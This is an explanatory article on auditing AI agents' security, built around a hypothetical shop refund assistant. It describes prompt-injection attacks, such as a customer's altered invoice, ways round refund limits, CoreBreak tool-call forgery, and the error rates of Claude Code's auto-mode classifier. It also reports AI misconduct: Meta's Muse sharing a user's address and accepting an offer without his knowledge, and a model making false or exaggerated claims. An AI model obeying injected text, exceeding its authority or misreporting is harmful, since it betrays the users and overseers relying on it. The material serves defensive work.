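An auditor may find a suspicious flow in the code that no input can trigger. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines static analysis with test runs to try to identify which flows can be triggered.

1. A program parses the agent's code and configuration into a graph. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and the interface to the model. The edges are calls and flows of data or control between them.
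2. The system attaches possible weaknesses to the nodes, taken from public vulnerability databases and from a scan of the code by a language model. It also records the agent's own defences, such as input checks and human approvals.
3. It searches for paths from places where outside text can enter to sensitive operations, and drops redundant paths.
4. For each remaining path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns. The agent runs it in a controlled environment with its usual defences in place, and the system checks whether a security violation occurred. Human experts then review the results.

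The study covered five widely used open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Nodes with possible weaknesses | Paths tested | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

An audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average. Twelve of the reported flaws are now listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The number of suspicious nodes poorly predicted the number of confirmed flaws. Goose had almost ten times as many suspicious nodes as Roo-Code but only two more confirmed flaws.

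Lv and colleagues also ran Agent Audit on two agents. It found no confirmed flaws in Langflow, where AgentLens found 11, and three in Aider, where AgentLens found eight. Its false alarms in Langflow included dummy keys in test files. These results are much weaker than 40 out of 42. Each team tested its own tool under favourable conditions, and the comparison counts only flaws that passed validation, but it still seems a good reason not to treat a scanner's raw count as the number of vulnerabilities.

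A confirmed flaw shows that at least one run can go wrong in that way, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. A test that fails to trigger a flaw does not prove that the path is safe. AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, made three attempts on its own and found no flaws in the first and two in each of the others, so the graph and the testing procedure help. However, the model may have seen some of these public flaws in training, and nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five agents. All five are coding agents, and a customer service agent may have different flaws.

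### Deriving a tool's effects from its code

A model chooses tools by their descriptions, which can be incomplete. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that applications derive a tool's effects from its code instead of relying on its description.

Their main example is a tool called `write_file`, whose description promises only to write content to a file. They added a line that also sends usage figures, including the size of the content, to an outside service. The analysis looks for calls to library functions that touch files or the network, and traces which of the tool's inputs can influence them. For `write_file`, the resulting summary, or synopsis, has three entries:

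- the path can influence a file write
- the content can influence a file write
- the content can influence a network write

The third entry shows the reporting that the description omits, so an application could refuse to use the tool on confidential code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a related scanner that reads an MCP server's code and tool descriptions and flags risky capabilities.

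The analysis considers every possible run, so it tends to be too strict. For example, `write_file` takes its path as an argument, so the analysis can't determine from the code alone whether it will write to a scratch folder or a system file. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each sensitive operation in a small sandbox, which limits what the operation can reach. A second analysis checks that the code uses these sandboxes everywhere and never alters their settings.

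A prototype was tested on three scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Static analysis alone stopped all three unacceptable versions, but it also stopped an acceptable one because it couldn't tell where a file would go. With the sandboxes added, the prototype handled all six versions correctly. These results are preliminary, and the tests used replayed sessions with policies supplied in advance. The prototype also handles only tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make such analysis easier than in Python or JavaScript, the usual languages for agents.

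For the shop, the obvious function to analyse is `send_email`. A synopsis could show whether it also passes the text of customers' emails to some other service. But the mail company has the code, so it would have to run the analysis and send the shop the result. The shop would then need evidence that the company analysed the same program that runs on its servers. Adam and colleagues suggest remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program a machine is running.

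### Tools that ran without the model

All of this assumes that tool calls come from the model. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak, in which that assumption failed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel accepted data in the form of a tool call, or a forged approval for one, without checking that a real model turn had led to it.

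In several cases the model never ran, so its instructions, its training to refuse harmful requests and any filters on its output were irrelevant. Exploiting one flaw required an authenticated user, exploiting others required control over parts of a session's stored history, and exploiting Vercel's required untrusted code already running inside a sandbox. In every case an attacker could reach only the tools that the agent already had.

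| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosted service | AWS fixed it on its servers by 31 July 2026 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit for Python | Google fixed it in version 2.5.0, on 16 July |
| Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode | Vercel fixed both on 10 July |
| Strands Agents for Python, open source | No code fix as of 5 August; the documentation warns developers |

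AWS and Google now reject tool calls that come from a caller. Google also compares each approval with the call it is supposed to cover, and Vercel's software accepts a request only if it matches a call the model was seen to make. The faulty versions did not check provenance, the record of where a piece of text or a tool call came from. The published advisories do not address whether anyone had used the flaws against a live system.

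A fault like this is visible in code. The Strands repository is public, and a comment marks the branch that skips the model. A proposal in April 2026 to remove the branch warned of the danger, but the project closed it in June without adopting it. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* treats the behaviour as part of a design in which an agent trusts its message history and developers must not build that history from sources they don't control. Whether a Strands application is vulnerable therefore depends on the application's own code.

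Besides studying what the model may call, an auditor of the refund assistant should list everything in the code that can start `issue_refund` and everyone who can write to a stored conversation. If a call came from somewhere other than the model, the $200 check would still work because it is inside the function above, but the request to "check the return policy first" would have no effect.

### Shells and hosted tools

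Taint tracking, like the tool list, reveals little about what a shell tool will do. It can trace data through `issue_refund` to a specific payment, but through a shell only to "run this command". Adam and colleagues found that their analysis could not cover shell commands, databases or web services, so it has to make worst-case assumptions about them. The auditor can still read the configuration of the environment in which the shell runs, including its files, installed programs, network access and credentials. These set the outer limit of what a command can do, though that limit is usually wide.

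Hosted tools create a different gap, because the provider can change them without any change in the customer's repository. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the company's bulletin on its CoreBreak flaw, tells customers they need to do nothing, since the fix applies automatically to all requests. This was good for security, but it also changed the behaviour of customers' agents. An audit in June would have described software that was no longer running in August, and a harmful change could arrive in the same way.

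An auditor can do some monitoring from outside the server. Agent Audit has a command that connects to a running MCP server and reads its tool descriptions without running the tools. The command checks for hidden instructions and for tools whose names closely resemble those of another server. A separate rule detects changes from an earlier baseline. The shop could therefore notice if the mail company rewrote the description of `send_email`, but these checks would not detect a change to the function if the description stayed the same.

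According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security, which sells security products, found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where outsiders cannot verify the deployed code. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70%. The magazine's account leaves unclear whether these figures cover all the MCP servers Ox examined or only those it flagged as suspicious. If they cover only the flagged servers, they are weak evidence about the typical server.

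### The Claude Code leak

Most of the studies above used open-source agents, whose code anyone can read. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made a leading commercial product open to similar inspection when it published a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a file that let outsiders reconstruct the original source. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the release exposed more than 512,000 lines of code across 1,900 files. Anthropic removed the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times. The company called the release a packaging mistake caused by human error and said no customer data or credentials had leaked.

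The code showed that Claude Code had more than 40 tools, each with its own module and permission gates. A controlling agent could start subagents and delegate tasks and permissions to them. The code also showed how the product handled compaction, the replacement of older parts of a long context with something shorter. It first cut stored tool results. As a conversation approached the context limit, it wrote a structured summary of up to 20,000 tokens. In a third stage, it compressed the whole conversation and then added back recently used files, current plans and relevant skills. This matters to an auditor because after compaction the model may be acting on a summary of a document instead of the document itself. An auditor can tell from the code when compaction happens, but not what a given summary omits, because that depends on the run.

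Other parts of the source were easier to misread. Several features, including an agent that would run permanently in the background, were in the code but switched off in the published build, so someone who read only the source could have concluded that the product already offered them. Another feature, an "undercover mode", let the agent contribute to public code repositories without leaving any sign of its involvement.

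The leak did not include the model's weights, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The leaked code was for a command-line program that runs on the user's machine, so it would not have included the software that Anthropic runs on its servers. A reader could learn from the half a million lines of code which actions needed permission, but not which actions the model would choose.

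The files contained one figure about a model's conduct. According to them, a version of an unreleased model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. An auditor could not have worked this out from the scaffold code, and the figure presumably came from Anthropic's own tests.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually have to rely on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It records 45 items for each agent, including its tools, approval requirements, monitoring, sandboxing and safety testing. The companies had four weeks to make corrections.

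Public information was missing for 227 of the 1,350 items. Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 items were blank. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. An evaluation of the model alone does not cover the tools, credentials and permission rules that a company has put around it. Nearly all the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so differences in what they can do to the outside world come largely from their scaffolds.

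A blank item in the Index means that the researchers found nothing public, though the company may still have done the work. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so their comments filled few of the gaps. The Index records what developers say about their agents, and its researchers did not test the agents. A documented sandbox is therefore a claim by the developer, and checking it would require access to the configuration.

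Some developers have published system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI published prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Publishing the refund assistant's prompt would show outsiders the shop's instructions to the model, but not the line of code that holds refunds above $200, the payment key's permissions, or the names of the people who can edit the policy folder.

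## What do tool permissions guarantee?

Code enforces the shop's $200 limit, so the limit can support a guarantee that an instruction to the model can't. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, points out that people want agents to be flexible, which makes it hard to get strong guarantees by constraining an agent's reasoning. He therefore argues for a deterministic layer around the agent that restricts what it can do. How much such a layer guarantees depends on what it checks.

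### Four kinds of limit

The shop can limit its assistant through credentials, access checks on the data it fetches, rules on tool calls, and a sandbox.

A credential is the key or account a tool uses to act. If the shop's payment key permits only refunds, the payment provider will refuse a transfer even if the shop's code has a bug. Limiting the key in this way follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each part of a system only the access its job requires.

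Access checks at retrieval time control what enters the context. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute to apply the user's access rights when the software fetches data, and to filter the results before the model receives them. In the shop, `get_order` can currently read any customer's order. With these checks, code would take the customer's identity from her login and return only her orders. An instruction telling the model to keep other customers' orders private would be weaker, because someone might persuade the model to ignore it.

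Permission rules allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person, depending on the tool and sometimes on the arguments. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend default-deny, which blocks every call that no rule permits.

A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. It matters most for a shell tool, because a rule based on the text of a command may not cover what a script does. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an isolated environment, and the only way out is through a gateway that checks each tool call.

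| Limit | What it guarantees, if it works correctly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment key for refunds only | The key can't make a transfer | Which refunds the assistant issues |
| Order lookup restricted to the logged-in customer | `get_order` never returns another customer's order | What the model does with this customer's order |
| Amount rule in `issue_refund` | No single refund above $200 without an employee's approval | Whether a smaller refund is right |
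| Sandbox | A command can't reach files or hosts outside it | What a command does to the files and hosts inside |

Tighter limits require more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuration and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

### Written rules and enforced rules

The shop's 30-day limit is only a sentence in a document. Developers who use Claude Code write many such sentences in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that 84–96% of the security rules extracted from such files had no matching control in the scaffold. The figure comes from *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026), which examined a slightly narrower question.

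Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "never" and "must". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and judged whether Claude Code documents a built-in control that could enforce each whole rule without added code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 extracts. The number of rules with such a control depends on how closely the control has to match the rule.

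| Standard | Matching control | No matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's labels, all 870 rules | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| One practitioner, lenient reading | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Both practitioners after resolving disagreements, strict reading | 4.4% | 95.6% |

A deny rule can enforce the instruction "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a software package. It cannot enforce "Run npm publish only when cutting a release", because it would stop every release and the permission system cannot determine whether one is under way. The built-in controls also cannot enforce "Never commit secrets", since they match commands and file paths but do not inspect file contents.

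A rule without a match may still be enforced. Yan did not count hooks, which are scripts the scaffold can run before a tool call, or examine whether teams enforced their rules in other ways. Hooks are also part of the scaffold, so Shah and Kathrotia's phrase "matching harness control" is too broad. The files came from the top results of a GitHub search and belonged mostly to young, little-known projects. In a second collection of files, the language model found matches for 25.1% of the rules. The exact share is uncertain, but only a minority of rules had a match under every standard and in both collections.

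Sentences that no control enforces can still influence a model. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But nothing shows a developer which sentences are enforced. Settings can be misleading too. Claude Code's sandbox accepts a list of allowed internet domains, but the list blocks nothing unless the developer also turns on a strict setting. Yan's own reference table described one setting as restricting which directories an agent can access, when it actually grants access to more. Yan found the mistake in a later check, and it had not changed any labels.

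### Checks on argument values

A scaffold may offer the model only four tools and still accept any values the model writes for them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let developers choose which tools the model gets, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it.

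In one audit's demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The call had the right form because the account identifier was a string. The audit has a single author and covers only defaults in public code. Developers can add their own checks, such as a $200 limit, and Stripe's servers may apply others, but the audited frameworks don't supply such a limit by default.

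Even this limit has to be written carefully. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's checking program, tests each call against a fixed policy. An early version compared the amount with the ceiling and let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. The shop's line `if amount_usd > 200` has the same fault. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the code would make the payment without a hold. It would do the same with a negative amount. The payment provider would probably reject both, but the protection would then come from the provider rather than the shop's code. The corrected ScopeGate requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

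Progent, a research system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, goes further by adapting the rules to the task. A language model drafts and updates rules on tool names and arguments, and ordinary code then checks each call against them. The code gives the same answer every time for the same call and rules. To control changes, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Suppose the model proposes raising the shop's limit from $200 to $250. The solver can look for an amount *a* that the new rule allows and the old one did not:

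$$(0\le a\le 250)\;\land\;\lnot(0\le a\le 200)$$

An amount of $225 satisfies this condition, so the change expands the assistant's powers and requires approval. If the model proposed a limit of $150, no amount would satisfy the corresponding condition, so the change would only narrow the assistant's powers.

Mellafe Zuvic rejects any policy that comes from a model's output, even indirectly, because whatever corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the rule for it. Progent's initial rules come from a model, and its approval step only partly answers this objection, depending on how reliable the approval is. A deterministic check can still enforce a rule that is wrong for the task. Some other designs also track where each argument's value came from, which matters most when outsiders can write part of the context.

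### Two refunds of $180

Suppose a customer buys two speakers for $180 each in a single order, then asks for her money back on both. If the model writes one refund of $360, the scaffold holds it for an employee to review. If it writes two refunds of $180, each passes the $200 rule, and the shop pays $360 without anyone reviewing it. The model may split the refund because it is handling the speakers one at a time, without trying to evade the rule.

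The code worked as written, but the shop wanted a person to look at large payouts, and the rule checks each payout separately. ScopeGate's money ceiling also applies to each call separately, as does the example policy Brooker prints, which allows refunds under $500 and would therefore allow two of $480.

To catch this, the scaffold has to keep a running total for each order. If the shop has already paid refunds *r*₁ to *r*ₙ on an order, a new refund *a* should go out without approval only when

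$$a+\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\le 200$$

The function could then look like this:

```python
@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount_usd: float):
    with refunds.lock(order_id):
        total = refunds.total(order_id) + amount_usd
        if not (amount_usd > 0 and total <= orders.price(order_id)):
            return reject(order_id, amount_usd)
        if total > 200:
            return hold_for_employee(order_id, amount_usd)
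        return payments.refund(order_id, amount_usd)
```

| Call | Amount | Already refunded | New total | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | $0 | $180 | Pays | Pays |
| 2 | $180 | $180 | $360 | Pays | Holds for an employee |

The first `if` also rejects negative amounts, NaN, and refunds that would exceed the price of the order. The lock makes calls on the same order run one at a time. Without it, two simultaneous calls could both read a total of $0. The total has to come from a database that the model can't edit, because the conversation is an unreliable record. Shah and Kathrotia describe a related failure, in which an agent that retried a task or resumed after a crash could use a single approval several times. Storing the number of uses outside the prompt fixed this.

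Brooker also mentions a policy of one refund per order, up to the purchase price. This would also stop the second $180 refund, but it would block a legitimate second refund when a customer returns one speaker this week and the other next week. The running total would miss two $180 refunds on separate orders. The shop might add totals per customer and per day, but it would then have to decide how many honest customers it is willing to delay.

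These rules can't establish whether a customer deserves a refund. If a customer writes that her $89 headphones arrived broken, code can check the price, the delivery date, her earlier refunds, and whether the warehouse has scanned a returned parcel. It can't determine whether the headphones broke in the post or after delivery. The model has to judge that from her message, perhaps with a photograph, and an employee would have to make much the same judgment.

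These rules also can't make the assistant pay a refund that the shop owes. They only limit what it does, so an assistant that wrongly refused every refund would not break any of them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark for coding agents in which agents failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden.

### Approval by a person

When the shop's code holds a refund, an employee has to approve it, but the hold doesn't guarantee that the employee will think about it first. People who see many such requests may start approving them by habit, which developers call approval fatigue.

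Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many users also avoid some or all of the prompts. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that allow some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

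Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a feature in which a model handles approvals instead of a person.

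| | Commands blocked, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 | 89% |
| Blocked by the classifier but approved by the tester | 800 | 76% |
| Blocked by the tester but allowed by the classifier | 6 | 0.6% |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. By these counts, requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

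The study is better than most evidence on this question because every tester encountered a dangerous command and nobody was told to look for one. But Anthropic commissioned it, sells the product, and published it to support a change to that product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk. Being watched could also have made them more careful. The post doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this study. Some of the 75-percentage-point gap would probably remain even after large corrections for these problems, but 13.6% isn't necessarily the rate for all human approvers.

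An employee who reviews five held refunds a day, with the order and earlier payments on the screen, is doing a different job from a developer who clicks through dozens of prompts. Meta has tried to use this difference in its personal assistant, Muse. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives worried that users would approve requests reflexively, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized.

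### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a call goes through these steps.

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. It allows tools on a fixed list that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search.
3. It allows edits to files inside the project directory, which the developer can review later.
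4. It sends everything else to the classifier, a second language model. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results.
5. The classifier answers with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the call, it considers the call again with written reasoning, and the second answer stands.
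6. A blocked call goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad call. It also withholds tool results because they may contain prompt injection. As a result, if the agent tries to delete "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to check whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up.

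*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the earlier of the two posts, gives these error rates:

| Test set | First answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees: safe calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The written reasoning removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

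In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorize overwriting the code's shared history. Like the question of whether a refund was deserved, this depends on what someone's words justify.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and announced on 22 October that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. To support the change, Anthropic reports that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Another model graded the harm, and the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the gap may partly reflect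 differences between users or tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The change moves a decision from a person to a second model, which is also hard for an auditor to examine. Anyone can print the classifier's default rules with a command, but they are prose that a model has to interpret, like the sentences in CLAUDE.md. Even a rule that Anthropic calls a "hard deny", such as the one against sending secrets to an outside service, works only if the classifier recognizes that an action falls under it. The classifier's first answer is usually to allow the call, and in those cases it writes no reasoning.

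The classifier is easier to test than a person, because an auditor with access can run it on ten thousand recorded calls and count its errors. The resulting error rate can't guarantee that the classifier will block the next dangerous command. Deny rules written by the user still apply before the classifier, so a developer who needs certainty that a particular command will be blocked can write a rule for it.

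### The Muse sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without his knowledge. Robb was out when the buyer arrived that night, but a message from his account read "Yep, I'm here!"

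Robb had given Muse an "always allow" permission for Marketplace messages, but he expected another prompt before it accepted an offer or shared his address. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that the permission covered a reply template containing the address, and that a Meta executive found "no breach of privacy controls". The executive may well be right, because Muse had authority to send all of those messages. Robb objected to their content. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* notes that the screenshots he posted do not explain why Muse generated that content.

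Meta says that a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. Sentinel presumably let these replies through because Robb had already allowed them.

The permission applied to sending messages, which can contain almost anything, so it treated "Yes, it's still available" and "Come by at nine" as the same action. If Muse had to accept offers through a separate tool, with the price and pickup time as arguments, code could require Robb's approval for each acceptance and enforce his lowest price. For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum, and Meta acknowledged the error. The refund assistant has the same weakness because it could use `send_email` to promise a customer $500 without triggering the check in `issue_refund`.

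Afterwards, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it replied that it would. This was another written instruction, and the screenshots show no control to enforce it. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

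## What changes when the model reads text written by outsiders?

While Muse was selling Matt Robb's keyboard, it was reading messages from a stranger. The refund assistant reads text from outsiders in every conversation, because each customer's messages and uploaded files go into its context alongside the shop's instructions. A customer may ask for a refund but has no authority to change how the shop decides on one. The assistant's security depends partly on whether the model distinguishes customers' requests from the shop's instructions.

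### One stream of tokens

Before the model runs, software joins the whole context into one sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence show where the shop's instructions, a customer's message or a tool result begins. Developers train models to prioritize the shop's instructions over tool results, but this is a learned tendency, and the network processes every token with the same weights.

Other software can keep commands and data apart. A database program can accept a query and a customer's name through separate inputs, so it never runs the name as a command. If a developer instead joins both into one string, someone can type a database command into the name field. This attack is called SQL injection, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after it. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking,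 in which users try to get a model to say something its developer has forbidden. The usual victim of prompt injection is the user or the company running the system, and the attacker may never talk to the model directly.

An injection mainly corrupts the answer of a chatbot without tools, but a model with tools can also act on it. For example, a customer might upload an invoice that contains a sentence addressed to the assistant. If the model takes that sentence for an instruction, it might write an `issue_refund` call, or look up somebody else's order and put the address in its reply. In both cases the scaffold receives an ordinary, well-formed tool call. Retrieval brings in text from more authors, and a passage from a web page or a shared folder can contain such a sentence without anyone in the conversation having seen it.

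### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate outward. With all three in place, an attacker who writes some of the untrusted text may be able to get the model to send out the private data. Willison lists such attacks on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. This protects the data but leaves the model as easy to mislead.

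Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. All three can be checked in the shop's code and configuration.

| Property | Where an auditor looks | The refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It processes untrusted text | The code that assembles the context | Customers' messages and files |
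| It has access to private data or sensitive systems | Credentials and function bodies | `get_order` reads any customer's order, and the payment key moves money |
| It changes state or communicates outward | Tool list and network rules | `issue_refund`, `send_email` and the chat replies |

Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes as well as leaks. In the shop, restricting `get_order` to the logged-in customer's orders would stop an injection from exposing anyone else's, but the injection could still lead to a wrong payment. Removing `send_email` would achieve little, since the chat reply also reaches the customer, who may be the attacker.

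The shop can't stop reading untrusted text without closing its help desk. Under the Rule of Two, it could remove the assistant's access to orders and payments, so that it only answers general questions, or have an employee confirm every refund and email. Meta also allows an agent's abilities to change within a session. An agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. Meta warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail if people confirm requests blindly, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts.

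The code can't show, however, whether the model will obey a particular text. Tests can show how often it obeyed the texts in the test, but an attacker is free to write others. Willison points out that in web security a product that catches 95% of attacks gets a failing grade. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

$$1-0.95^{\,n}$$

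which passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt.

### How often injections work, and how common they are

A test from 2026 gives some recent rates. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, gave two models a software project that included a folder of secrets, such as access keys. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected texts, and separately ran 11 tasks in which the user openly asked for the secrets or posed as someone entitled to them. An attack succeeded if a secret appeared in the agent's output. These are the results without the protection that the paper proposes:

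| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Malicious request from the user | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Zero successes in 120 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%. The same ten texts appeared in all of these trials, so they were not independent and the uncertainty is larger. Odersky and colleagues also cite evidence that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. Still, the result suggests that Sonnet is hard to fool with a fixed set of injections and that the choice of model matters considerably.

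In April 2026, Google reported a search for prompt injections on public web pages in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google used software to find known phrases, its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people to review the results. Most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection. Many of the rest were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or notices telling AI agents to go away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google thought these were mostly experiments by individual site owners.

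Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the starting number may have been very small. The archive also excludes most social media, and a search for known phrases misses unusual ones. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated because AI agents are now more capable and therefore more valuable as targets. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

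### CaMeL and the altered invoice

Some researchers have therefore stopped relying on the model to resist injected text. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that limits what injected text can affect even if the model obeys it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

1. A planner model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads files, emails or other untrusted text.
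2. A reader model extracts values from untrusted text, such as an amount or an address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the planner's program. It attaches a label to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy engine passes the arguments and their labels to a rule, which is an ordinary Python function. The rule allows or denies the call.

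Suppose order A-1042 contained headphones for $89 and a case for $60, and the customer is returning only the case. She uploads an invoice that she has altered to show a refund of $149, and asks the shop to pay what the invoice says. The planner might write this program:

```python
amount = ask_reader("What refund does the invoice state?", upload)
issue_refund("A-1042", amount)
```

The shop's existing checks would let the payment through, since $149 is below $200 and does not exceed the price of the order. In CaMeL, `amount` carries an untrusted label because the reader took it from the customer's file. The shop could add this rule for `issue_refund`:

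```python
def refund_rule(amount):
    if amount.label != "trusted":
        return deny("The amount came from untrusted text")
    return allow()
```

The rule blocks the call. It would allow the call if the program took the $60 from the order record instead and the shop had marked its order database as trusted. If the invoice also contained a hidden instruction, the model reading the invoice might follow it and return a different value, but it could not add a tool call to the program. An auditor can establish all this from the interpreter and the rule, without predicting how either model will respond to the invoice.

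CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop. If a customer types "refund me $149" in the chat, the planner may copy the number into its program. Nikolaou and colleagues use four labels, ordered from most to least trusted: trusted, user, untrusted, and output of the reader. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their labels. The shop could mark the typed amount as "user" and require "trusted" for refunds. But the customer's message would still influence which program the planner writes. To prevent that, the shop would have to give the planner a fixed request and treat the customer's message as untrusted text too.

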